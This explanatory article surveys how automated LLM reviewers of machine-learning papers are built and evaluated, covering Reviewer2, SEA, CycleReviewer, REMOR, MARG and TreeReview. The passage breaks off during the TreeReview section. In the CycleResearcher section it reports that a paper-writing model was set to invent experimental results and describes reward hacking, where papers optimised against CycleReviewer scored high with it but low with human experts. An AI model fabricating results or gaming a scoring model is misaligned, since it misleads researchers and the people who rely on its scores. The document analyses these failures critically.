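# Automated Reviewers of Machine Learning Papers: How They Are Built and Where They Fail

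## What automated reviewers do and how they came about

An automated reviewer is a computer system that takes a research paper and writes a peer review of it, with or without scores. Current systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text. The language model inside a reviewing system is called its underlying model. Developers can often replace it with a newer one without changing the rest of the design, so a poor review may come from the design, the model or both. Most of the research concerns papers in machine learning. That field also builds these systems, and the way it publishes papers explains a good deal about them.

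### Peer review at a machine learning conference

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large yearly conferences. Three of the biggest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline. The conference then assigns it to other researchers, usually about four, who review it without seeing the authors' names.

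Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* shows that ICLR reviewers in 2026 wrote a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and gave an overall rating, a confidence level and separate scores for soundness, contribution and presentation. These fields reflect two judgements, which ICLR's *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* calls correctness (does convincing evidence support the main claims?) and significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). The conference's chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely subjective. An automated reviewer that gives one overall score has to combine the two judgements.

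The authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the rebuttal, writes a short meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. The NeurIPS organisers wrote in *Refining the Review Cycle*, a 2026 notice to area chairs, that this judgement "largely determines our program". In practice, area chairs' recommendations usually follow the scores closely. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a simple statistical model to 28,476 ICLR papers, using only the year and the average and spread of each paper's scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time.

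### Why the training data comes from ICLR and NeurIPS

Training a machine to review papers requires many papers paired with their reviews, but most journals keep reviews private. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where the public can read its submissions, reviews and replies, including the reviews of rejected papers. NeurIPS has also published reviews, but with more restrictions.

Yuan, Liu and Neubig (2021), in *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?*, collected 28,119 reviews of 8,877 papers from ICLR 2017–2020 and NeurIPS 2016–2019. All 3,333 rejected papers came from ICLR, because NeurIPS released reviews only for papers it had accepted. A model trained on the NeurIPS reviews alone would therefore have no examples of how reviewers treat rejected papers. Far more reviews are available now, with 134,912 in Huang's data for ICLR 2017–2025.

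In many tests, developers also use the same public record as the answer key, comparing a system's review or score with what the human reviewers wrote. Errors in human reviewing therefore affect both the training and the evaluation of these systems.

### Growth in submissions

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, according to *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, an organiser's account. In 2025 it received 21,575 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025 by Huang's count, which includes withdrawn papers. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. ICML 2026 had more than 24,000 papers. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026)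 passed on an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027, about three times the 2026 total.

The number of reviewers has kept pace with submissions, at least at NeurIPS. The conference had 1,474 active reviewers in 2014, fewer than one per submission, and its 2025 fact sheet lists 21,921, slightly more than one per submission. But expertise has become scarce. The ICLR chairs point out that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and that newcomers may miss common mistakes in experimental design or misjudge what is new. They also blame AI tools that let people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims those people cannot check. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. For 2027, the conference limited every author to 20 papers and allowed new authors only one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

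### How far human reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, two committees independently reviewed the same set of papers, about a tenth of the submissions, and reached different decisions on 43 of 166 (25.9%). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalysed the data and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion.

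The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and also that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. The second figure sounds far worse than the first, but they describe the same result. The counts show why:

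| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Committee B rejected 107 of the 206 papers that committee A accepted (52%), and committee A rejected 96 of the 195 that committee B accepted (49%). The first percentage is lower because its denominator includes the 580 papers that both committees rejected.

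Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would disagree on about 35% of papers and have about 46 acceptances in common, but the real committees had 99 in common. This suggests that both committees recognise something in the papers they accept, though a good deal of luck remains near the acceptance line. Huang estimates that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, which is similar to the real committees' rate, and finds no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. The method is indirect, and with four reviewers per paper it somewhat overstated agreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

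This limits what comparing an automated reviewer's scores with human scores can show. The average scores of the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If each committee's average is the paper's true quality plus independent noise, a machine that scored true quality exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with either committee. So when a system's scores don't fully agree with human scores, either the system or the humans may be wrong. The experiments compared decisions and scores, so they don't show how far reviewers agree on particular flaws. Two people can notice the same missing experiment and differ only on how much it matters.

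### Three uses

Developers and conferences use automated reviewers for three different jobs, and an error costs something different in each.

One use of automated reviewers is to give authors feedback. Before the ICLR 2027 deadline, authors could send drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, whose comments went only to them and played no part in the review process (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Authors know their own papers, so they can usually dismiss a mistaken criticism quickly.

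Another use is to help human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment in which ICML 2026 allowed some reviewers limited help from language models and forbade it to others. A mistaken criticism is more dangerous here, because a hurried reviewer may adopt it and count it against the paper. The two uses sometimes overlap. AISTATS, a statistics and AI conference, releases an AI review to authors together with the human ones, according to the timetable in its 2027 *Call for Papers*.

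The last job is to supply a score that steers automated research, in which case perhaps nobody reads the review. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CycleReviewer, a model trained to imitate human scores, which is used to reward a second model, CycleResearcher, for the papers it writes. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a system named ARIS that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. This gain is hard to interpret, because if the same reviewer both prompts the revisions and scores the result, some of the gain may come from fitting the draft to that reviewer's habits. Random errors in a score do limited harm when a person reads it, but a program that optimises against the score will tend to find and exploit its systematic errors.

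### Recall and precision

Studies of the quality of criticisms often use two measures. Recall is the share of a paper's real flaws that a review catches, and precision is the share of the flaws the review reports that are real.

If a paper has 8 real flaws and a review makes 10 criticisms that identify 6 of them, each once, recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and precision is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the system then adds 20 more criticisms, one of which identifies a seventh real flaw, recall rises to 7 out of 8, about 88%, while precision drops to 7 out of 30, about 23%. A system can nearly always raise recall by making more criticisms. An author with weeks to revise might accept the lower precision, but an area chair with a large batch of papers probably would not. Neither measure accounts for importance, so a typo and a faulty proof count equally unless the researchers separate them.

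The example also assumes that somebody knows all 8 flaws, but nobody has such a list for real papers. Researchers often use the human reviews instead, so a correct criticism that no human reviewer made counts as a false alarm.

### From summarisation to language models

Early programs did simpler tasks than writing a full critique. According to Yuan and colleagues, Bartoli and others tried generating reviews in 2016 by swapping terms and reordering sentences. Other researchers trained models to predict from a paper's text whether a conference would accept it.

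Yuan and colleagues treated reviewing as a kind of summarising in which the summary also assesses the paper. They identified eight aspects a review may cover, including originality, soundness, replicability and clarity. Six students marked these aspects by hand in 1,000 reviews, and the researchers used the marked reviews to train a program that labelled the rest. They then trained summarisation models to write reviews from papers and measured, among other things, how many aspects a review covered, how many of its negative comments came with evidence, and how much of that evidence human judges found valid.

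The generated reviews covered more aspects of a paper than human reviews did and often summarised its core idea accurately, but on many aspects they made false statements about the paper. Wide coverage is therefore a poor sign of quality, because a review that comments on originality counts as covering it even if the comment is wrong. The paper describing the system opens with a short review of itself that the system generated. This review claims that the model "is not very good at summarizing the paper", although the researchers had found that summarising was what it did best. They concluded that such a system could not replace human reviewers but might assist them.

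OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Wu and colleagues, models began to process whole manuscripts and produce credible, complete reviews around 2023. That year, Liang and others published one of the first studies of feedback from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Wu and colleagues group it both with studies in which people judge machine feedback and with studies that compare machine feedback with human reviews. Much of the later testing relies on these two approaches.

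Studies of this kind could rely on prompting, which means giving a model written instructions without changing the model. Wu and colleagues describe the reviews produced by simple prompts as too positive and generic, and often not in the form a conference requires. Many developers therefore turned to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, in this case papers paired with reviews. One fine-tuned reviewer, OpenReviewer, is a version of Meta's small Llama-8B model trained on 79,000 reviews. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, though some methods change only 0.01% to 3% of them, according to Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review*.

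A reviewer built from prompts can switch to a stronger underlying model quickly, while a fine-tuned reviewer has to be retrained. Reviewer2 (2024), SEA (2024) and CycleReviewer (2025) are fine-tuned on human reviews. Other developers changed how a system produces its review. TreeReview (2025) divides the task into a tree of increasingly narrow questions about the paper, and DeepReview (2025) has separate stages for checking novelty, assessing the paper on several dimensions and testing whether its own criticisms are sound.

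## Reviewer2 and other models trained on human reviews

Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024), in *REVIEWER2*, found that a model fine-tuned on human reviews wrote vaguer reviews the longer they trained it. They give an example from three points in training, where about 1,000 steps make one full pass through the data:

| Training steps | Extract from the generated review |
|---|---|
| 500 | "The paper proposes a simple and efficient differentiable data generation pipeline." |
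| 1,000 | "The authors have done extensive experiments to validate the effectiveness of the proposed method." |
| 2,000 | "The paper is well-written and straightforward. The method is technically sound." |

The first extract fits only a paper about generating data, while the last would fit a large share of the papers at any conference.

### Why imitation produces generic reviews

Gao and colleagues describe this drift as regression to the mean. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to give each successive word of a human review a higher probability. But a paper usually has several reviews that differ. Suppose one reviewer questions a step in a proof, another wants a larger dataset, and both remark that the paper is clearly written. The model receives the same paper with two different target reviews, and nothing in its input indicates which reviewer to imitate. Because the remark about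 clear writing appears in both reviews and the objection to the proof in only one, training makes the model more likely to produce the remark.

Training on human reviews teaches a model to reproduce the range of reviews a paper might get, not their average. A perfect imitator would raise the objection to the proof as often as human reviewers do, so if it wrote many reviews, some would include it. The drift therefore comes partly from the model's inability to tell which objections a particular paper is likely to draw, and a stronger underlying model should be better at this. But even a stronger model wouldn't know which reviewer to imitate, because the training isn't designed to provide that information.

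Gao and colleagues generated ten reviews of one paper with a single fine-tuned model and ten with Reviewer2, then plotted them with the human reviews on a map that places similar texts close together. The single model's reviews clustered near the middle of the human ones, while Reviewer2's were more spread out and closer to individual human reviews. The comparison covered only one paper, and such maps can distort distances.

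### Reviewer2's two models

Reviewer2 supplies the missing information by using two fine-tuned models. The first reads the paper *p* and writes an aspect prompt *x*, a short list of questions that the review should address. The second reads both *p* and *x* and writes the review *y*.

In training, the second model receives each human review together with the questions that review answers. Two reviews of the same paper therefore come with different inputs, so the model is less likely to produce only the points they share. Authors can also use the prompt to ask for comments on a particular aspect of a draft.

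Both models are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Gao and colleagues adapted it to accept about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a complete paper. Earlier systems often worked from selected sentences.

Gao and colleagues also ran Reviewer2 on their own paper. The questions in the aspect prompt covered the paper's contribution, the strengths of the two-stage design, the weaknesses of the experiments and metrics, and the clarity of the writing, but the second model still had to work out what those strengths and weaknesses were. Under strengths, the review lists the paper's clear statement of the problem, which is that existing methods write generic reviews. Under weaknesses, it lists a lack of "clear motivation" for using two stages, although the generic reviews are the motivation. It also calls the comparison systems "not very convincing"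 without naming a better one.

### Reconstructing the missing prompts

Human reviewers don't publish a list of the questions they had in mind, so Gao and colleagues had to reconstruct one for each review. Their procedure, Prompt Generation with Evaluation (PGE), works as follows:

1. Llama-2-70B-Chat, a larger model from the same family, wrote questions for 100 randomly chosen reviews, and the researchers corrected these by hand.
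2. For every other review, the model read a random selection of finished examples and then wrote the questions that the review seemed to answer. Its instructions warned against "being too specific".
3. The same model rated the match between questions and review from 1 to 5, explaining its rating before giving it. A 5 means that the review answers every question and contains nothing that the questions don't ask for.
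4. If the rating was 5, the prompt entered the dataset and the pool of examples for later reviews. Otherwise the model tried again with new examples, up to a limit of five attempts.

The dataset contains 99,727 reviews of 27,805 papers. Nearly 99% of the reviews come from ICLR and NeurIPS, and the rest come from conferences on language processing. The dataset includes prompts for 97,960 of the reviews, and about 94% of reviews needed three attempts or fewer.

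The self-check is weaker than the strict pass mark suggests, because the same model writes and grades the questions and may repeat its own mistakes. PGE also runs without the paper as input, because Llama-2-70B-Chat could accept only 4,096 tokens and the papers average more than 6,000 words. The check can therefore establish whether a question matches a review, but not whether the review is right. If a reviewer misread a theorem, PGE writes a question about the theorem, and the second model learns to give the misreading as the answer.

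The training objective has the same limitation. It rewards the first model for reproducing the reconstructed questions and the second for reproducing the human review. Both models are therefore rewarded for reproducing reviewers' mistakes as much as their insights, and neither is rewarded for a correct criticism that no reviewer made.

### Measuring specificity and coverage

Gao and colleagues devised two measures to test whether the prompts solved the problem. Both use BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words.

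Specificity is the drop in similarity when the researchers compare a generated review with human reviews of other papers instead of its own:

$$\text{Specificity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max_n \text{sim}(\hat y_i,y_i^n)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max_n \text{sim}(\hat y_i,y_j^n)\Big]$$

Here *m* is the number of papers, ŷᵢ is the generated review of paper *i*, and yᵢⁿ is the *n*th human review of that paper. If a generated review scores 84 against the closest human review of its own paper and an average of 80 against the closest reviews of other papers, its specificity is 4. A review that would fit any paper equally well has a specificity of about 0.

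Over 2,000 training steps, specificity fell for the models trained without aspect prompts and rose for those trained with them. This held for papers from all six groups of conferences in the data. The prompts helped more when the model was given the whole paper rather than extracts. This is good evidence that the design counters the drift toward generic reviews, since the models compared were the same size and differed in their inputs. But specificity mostly measures whether a review is on the right subject. A false statement about a paper's main theorem can score as well as a true one, and a summary with no criticism may also score well.

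The other measure, which Gao and colleagues call coverability, compares how much generated reviews of a paper differ from one another with how much the human reviews differ:

$$\text{Coverability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(g_i-h_i)$$

For each paper, *gᵢ* is the average similarity between pairs of generated reviews, each written from a different prompt, and *hᵢ* is the average similarity between pairs of human reviews. A score of 0 means the generated reviews are as varied as the human ones, and a higher score means they are more alike. Reviewer2 scored between 2.91 and 5.09 in the six groups, while a version that read only extracts from each paper scored between 12.66 and 16.62.

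This result is weaker than the word "coverage" implies, because reviews can differ from one another as much as human reviews do and still miss every flaw that the humans found. The test also used prompts that PGE had derived from the human reviews. One was "What are the weaknesses for the experiment section?", which reveals where the reviewer found fault. The test shows that the second model responds to different prompts, but not that the first model would produce good ones from the paper alone. The single-model reviewer doesn't accept prompts, so the comparison is only between reading a full paper and reading extracts.

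In one comparison with the single-model reviewer, Gao and colleagues used the same reconstructed prompts. On average, the two systems' reviews were about equally similar to the human reviews, but Reviewer2's came closer to one particular human review. The design should produce this result, although the prompts again contained information from the human reviews. Reviewer2 also beat the single-model versions on text overlap and in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

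### Merging the reviews instead

In *Automated Peer Reviewing in Paper SEA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach to conflicting targets, merging all the reviews of a paper into one so that the model had only one to imitate. They did this because they regarded single reviews as often biased or partial, and because conferences use different review forms.

Yu and colleagues tried several models for merging each paper's reviews into one. Mistral-7B (a small open model) and GPT-3.5 tended to paste the original reviews together. GPT-4 combined them properly and gave evidence for each point, but it was expensive, so the team used it to merge the reviews for only 20% of the training papers and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the results. The fine-tuned model, SEA-S, then merged the reviews for the whole training set. Each merged review has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions,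 scores, and a decision with reasons. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, called SEA-E, to write these merged reviews from the papers.

Merging reviews makes the training target fuller. SEA-E writes reviews of nearly 800 tokens, while the same model wrote about 360 when trained on one randomly chosen review per paper. Yu and colleagues also expected merging to remove errors, but SEA-S receives only the reviews, not the paper. It can drop a claim that other reviews contradict, but when only one reviewer raises a problem, it cannot check whether the problem is real. SEA-E's training then rewards it for reproducing the merged text, even if the criticisms in it are wrong.

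A third model, SEA-A, estimates how well a review fits its paper. Its training target is a mismatch score, the difference between one reviewer's rating *sᵢ* and the average rating for the paper, with each rating weighted by the reviewer's stated confidence *c*:

$$\text{mismatch}_i=s_i-\frac{\sum_j c_j s_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Yu and colleagues give the example of a paper that four equally confident reviewers rated 2, 6, 6 and 6. The average is 5, so the first review has a mismatch of −3 and the others have +1. Yu and colleagues consider the first review lower in quality because its rating is so far from the average. But that reviewer might be the only one who found a fatal error in a proof. The mismatch score measures agreement with the other reviewers, so treating it as a measure of quality penalises dissenting reviews, including those that may matter most to the conference's decision.

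In the full system, SEA-A uses the text of the paper and each generated review to estimate the review's mismatch score. If the score is above a threshold, SEA-E writes the review again with the score added to its instructions. After ten failed attempts, the system keeps the review with the lowest score.

To check SEA-A, Yu and colleagues gave it reviews paired with the wrong papers. The average mismatch score rose, as it should, but often only slightly. For SEA-E's reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, it rose from 0.406 with the right paper to 0.426 with a random one. Since the score barely changes even when the paper is swapped, it is unlikely to reveal a false claim in a review of the right paper.

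### Using a simulated panel as a reward

CycleReviewer writes a separate review for each reviewer it simulates. In *CycleResearcher*, published at ICLR 2025, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-Large-2 on reviews from ICLR 2024. This model has 123 billion parameters, far more than the ones behind Reviewer2 and SEA. Their dataset has more than 16,000 reviews and 4,991 papers, and they used 4,189 of the papers for training. For each paper, CycleReviewer writes scored reviews, from the harshest reviewer to the most favourable, and then a senior reviewer's decision. The paper's overall score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

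This design keeps disagreement in the output. Weng and colleagues found that CycleReviewer's scores were spread out much like human scores, so the model avoids the simplest numerical form of regression to the mean, in which scores bunch in the middle. The similar spread doesn't prove that the right papers get the high and low scores. The model is still trained to reproduce the reviewers' text and scores, even when the reviewers were wrong.

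The score then becomes the reward for the paper-writing model, CycleResearcher. The researchers collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers. For each list, CycleResearcher wrote three papers and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest-scoring paper became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. A training method called SimPO then minimised this quantity for each pair:

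$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here *x* is the reference list, *y_w* and *y_l* are the preferred and rejected papers, π is the probability that CycleResearcher assigns to a text, and |*y*| is the text's length. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ sets the target margin between the preferred and rejected papers. Minimising this quantity makes the preferred paper more probable relative to the rejected one, after adjusting for length. Weng and colleagues added a second term that directly raises the probability of the preferred text, because without it the papers became repetitive and contained serious errors. They then repeated the process with newly written papers.

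Weng and colleagues openly state that they had CycleResearcher invent the experimental results in its papers to speed up training. The reward therefore can't depend on whether the results are true. A convincing invented table gets the same reward as a real one, and it may get a higher reward than a real table with disappointing numbers.

CycleReviewer scored machine-written papers selected by this reward above accepted papers, but human reviewers scored them below. Papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher averaged 5.36 from CycleReviewer, up from 5.12 before the reward-based training. When CycleReviewer picked the best of 100 generated papers, the average rose to 7.02, compared with the 5.69 it gave to accepted papers by human authors. Three human experts gave papers selected in the same way an average of 4.8, while ICLR's reviewers had given accepted papers 6.4.

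The experts read only ten of CycleResearcher's papers each, and the highest of 100 noisy scores is probably too high. Still, a gap of more than two points suggests that the selection favoured papers that CycleReviewer scores highly over papers that are good. Weng and colleagues warn about this risk, known as reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving its work. CycleResearcher might, for example, learn superficial writing habits that raise CycleReviewer's scores. Weng and colleagues propose updating both models together, which would help only if the updates included reliable judgements of the papers that CycleReviewer had scored too highly.

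### Rewarding kinds of sentences

Wu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on examples mainly teaches a model the style and structure of a review. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a complete review, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely. This lets the developer reward qualities that many human reviews lack.

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) used this method in *REMOR* to make reviews less shallow and less flattering. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. From 16,800 reviews of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020, they kept the tenth that scored highest on their own reward function. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote out reasoning for each of these reviews, and they fine-tuned the model on the reviews and reasoning together. Next, the model wrote four reviews of each paper,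 and training favoured those that scored better than the rest of the group.

The reward is a weighted sum of nine parts. For the first eight, a classifier labels the sentences of a review under eight headings: criticism, examples, importance and relevance, materials and methods, praise, presentation and reporting, results and discussion, and suggestions and solutions. A sentence can have several labels, and each part is roughly the share of sentences with that label. The ninth part is METEOR, a measure of word overlap, here between the review and the paper.

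Taechoyotin and Acuna trained two versions. REMOR-U gives every part of the reward a weight of 1. For REMOR-H, they estimated the weights from votes in which people chose between two reviews. Word overlap with the paper got 8.67 out of a total weight of 9, and criticism got 0.01, the smallest weight they allowed. They had only about 130 votes, and overlap scores are always tiny because a review is much shorter than a paper, which helps explain the large weight. Even with such small scores, overlap supplied about four-fifths of REMOR-H's reward. REMOR-H's reviews were long and repetitive, which Taechoyotin and Acuna attribute to the emphasis on overlap. They judged REMOR-U's reviews better in their own comparison, which was not blind.

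REMOR-U's average reward was 3.88, compared with 1.65 for human reviews. Since the researchers trained REMOR-U to raise this very number, the result shows that the training worked, but it doesn't establish that the reviews are better. The parts of the score are more informative:

| Part of the reward | Human reviews | REMOR-U |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.310 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.605 |
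| Importance and relevance | 0.118 | 0.564 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.175 | 0.548 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.189 | 0.322 |

The system was meant to correct excessive praise, but praise rose almost five times as much as criticism did. This follows from the objective, because with equal weights a sentence of praise counts as much as a sentence of criticism. A sentence that covers several headings counts more than a sentence that covers only one, which encourages sentences that praise the results, mention their importance and suggest a clearer table.

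No part of the reward checks whether a sentence is true. Taechoyotin and Acuna present some sample reviews selected for their contrast, including two of a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to a neural network. The human reviewer argued that an equation lacked a necessary term, without which the network could reduce its estimates of uncertainty to zero. REMOR-H's review called the method "somewhat incremental", asked for more experiments and criticised the writing. Someone who knows the field could check the human's objection against the equation, while REMOR-H's comments would suit many papers. The reward can count both as criticism, but it is no higher for a reviewer who worked through the equation.

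### Rewards that look at the content

Later developers have tried to reward the substance of reviews more directly. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) kept the nine parts of REMOR's reward and added two, one for agreement with descriptions of the reviewed paper's figures and one for agreement with an assessment of its novelty based on a literature search. Each new reward is the share of relevant sentences that agree with the supplied information, so a review with one such sentence can earn as much as a review with ten. Language models wrote this information, so a review that correctly contradicts a mistaken assessment loses reward. During training, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. Criticism also tended to move in the opposite direction from most of the original parts of the reward, including praise.

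*ReviewRL* (2025) combines three rewards, one for the right format, one based on a judge model's verdict, and one for matching the human rating. The last is exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)²/2σ²), where *s* and *ŝ* are the human and predicted ratings. It equals 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the ratings move apart. The training emphasises papers with very high or low ratings, partly to stop the model from regressing to the mean by giving everything a middling score, but the human rating is still the standard of correctness.

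Two systems reward reviews for grounding their statements in the paper or other sources. *ProReviewer* (2026) gives grounding and depth equal weight in its measure of content quality, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) includes a reward for citations that are consistent and factually supported. These rewards discourage made-up claims, which imitating human reviews alone does not do. But a criticism that refers to a real passage and cites a real paper can still be wrong about what follows from them.

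Models can also learn from authors' replies to reviews. For *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched about 40,000 criticisms with the parts of rebuttals that answered them. GPT-5.4 turned each pair into a statement of the problem and suggestions for fixing it, and the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. Like Gao and colleagues two years earlier, they found that fine-tuning could still produce fluent but generic comments. They therefore added reinforcement learning with a separate rubric for each criticism, specifying, for example, the evidence or experiment that matters for that paper. Human raters found the resulting suggestions more useful for revision, but technical accuracy still lagged behind.

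## TreeReview and reviewing by divided questions

*TreeReview*, by Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), uses an ordinary language model without further training. It splits a review into dozens of narrow questions, has the model answer each from a few passages of the paper, and merges the answers into a review. They designed it to address a problem that can affect any system that reads a whole paper and writes a whole review in one step.

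### Why one prompt over a long paper misses detail

The simplest automated reviewer puts the whole paper into a single prompt and asks a model to review it. The 80 ICLR and NeurIPS papers in Chang and colleagues' tests average about 19,000 tokens, and the facts behind one criticism may be far apart. For example, a claim may appear in the introduction and the setting that undermines it in an appendix. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that models struggle to connect distant parts of a long input and tend to overlook material in the middle, so a model can use parts of a paper poorly even when the whole paper fits in the prompt.

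A single prompt also combines many tasks, and a model can satisfy it with a general remark about each. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem. The model often ignored details of the instructions for checking experiments when the prompt also contained other tasks. It did much better when a separate copy of the model had only the experiments to check.

Part of this weakness comes from the underlying model, so it may shrink as models improve. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) gave a recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full text of 60 papers with one plain prompt. It raised 68.5% of the critical flaws in the combined pool found by human and automated reviewers.

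### MARG: several readers and a leader

D'Arcy and colleagues also had a more basic problem, because their version of GPT-4 accepted only 8,192 tokens. Their system, MARG (multi-agent review generation), splits the paper into passages of 4,096 tokens rather than summarising it, since a summary may drop a detail that contains a flaw. Each passage goes to a separate copy of GPT-4, called a worker. Another copy, the leader, has none of the paper's text. It sends messages to all the workers and collects their replies. Workers can't contact one another, so the worker with the results section gets information about the methods only if the leader passes it on.

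MARG runs three such groups, and each includes an "expert", which is the same model with special instructions but no extra knowledge. In the group that checks experiments, the expert designs experiments to test the paper's main claims, and the group compares them with the real ones. Without this step, the model could criticise bad experiments but had difficulty identifying missing ones. In the group that checks clarity, the expert writes questions about the paper, and those left unanswered by the text become comments. In the group that checks novelty and impact, the expert challenges the significance of the contribution. MARG doesn't search the literature, so this group can assess only the paper's own argument for novelty. Finally, a new group rewrites, splits or deletes each comment.

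D'Arcy and colleagues found that conversation alone didn't help when they compared two simpler versions of MARG with nearly the same instructions. One copy of GPT-4 that read the passages separately raised 10.62% of the human reviewers' comments, while a group that conferred without experts raised 8.49%. Full MARG raised 15.84%, but it also made about 20 comments per paper, compared with 12 and 9 for the simpler versions.

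D'Arcy and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found errors in 70%. In about half, the leader left out information that another copy needed, often a summary it had just written but not sent. They also followed 30 comments through the final check. In 47% of cases the system kept an invalid comment, and in 17% it did so because the model had ignored text it had been given. Giving a model short passages therefore doesn't guarantee that it reads them carefully, at least with the GPT-4 of 2023.

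One of these comments was a complaint that a paper gave no details of a particular experiment. A worker found the details in an appendix, and the leader judged the comment invalid. The leader then changed it into a minor complaint that the details were spread across several sections, instead of deleting it.

MARG also uses many tokens. Every message to the group makes each worker process its passage again, so a single exchange means processing the whole paper at least once, and the final check repeats such exchanges for every comment. D'Arcy and colleagues counted an average of 1.24 million input tokens and 51,000 output tokens per paper.

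### Building the tree of questions

TreeReview replaces this open conversation with a fixed procedure. One model, Gemini-2.0-Flash in Chang and colleagues' tests, plays two roles, a question generator *G* and an answerer *A*. The tree starts from the task of writing a comprehensive review, called the root, and *G* divides it into sub-questions, which it then divides in turn:

$$q_1,\dots,q_n=G(q,m,d)$$

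Here *q* is the question to divide, *d* is its depth in the tree, and *m* is the paper's title, abstract and table of contents. If *q* is specific enough, *G* returns nothing and *q* becomes a leaf, a question without sub-questions. For a paper that describes a way to turn tables of data into images, a broad question about methods might lead to one about the conversion, and then to a leaf about which parameter values the paper used.

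Chang and colleagues withhold the full text from *G* because they want exploratory questions that no single passage has shaped. The first questions therefore can't draw on anything that the abstract and headings don't reveal. For example, *G* can generate a question about whether a theorem's assumptions are reasonable, but it can't detect that the proof uses an extra one.

The tree has at most four levels, with the root at depth 1. The root can have up to five sub-questions, each of those up to four, and each of those up to three. A full tree therefore has 5 + 20 + 60 = 85 questions below the root before any follow-ups, and 60 of them are leaves. Many trees are probably smaller, because the model is prompted to generate the minimum number of questions that covers the subject.

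### Answering from the leaves upward

To answer the leaves, the system first splits the paper into passages of about 1,024 tokens, keeping paragraphs whole and labelling each passage with its section headings. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, then scores every passage *c* against the question:

$$\text{score}(c)=-\log p(q,s\mid c)$$

This is based on the probability *p* that the small model, having read the passage, assigns to the question *q* together with a fixed sentence *s*, which states that the documents contain the answer. A low score means that the passage makes the question more predictable, which the method treats as a sign of relevance. The three passages with the lowest scores go to the answerer:

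$$a=A(q,\{c_1,c_2,c_3\})$$

*A* must, under its prompt, use only these passages, cite evidence from them and acknowledge any gaps. Three passages make up about 16% of an average paper in the tests. Using so little text keeps the model focused, but 16% of a paper can't show that something is missing from the rest. If a parameter value appears only in the fourth-ranked passage, *A* may well answer that the paper doesn't give it.

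For a question with sub-questions, *A* merges their answers:

$$a=A(q,\{(q_1,a_1),\dots,(q_n,a_n)\})$$

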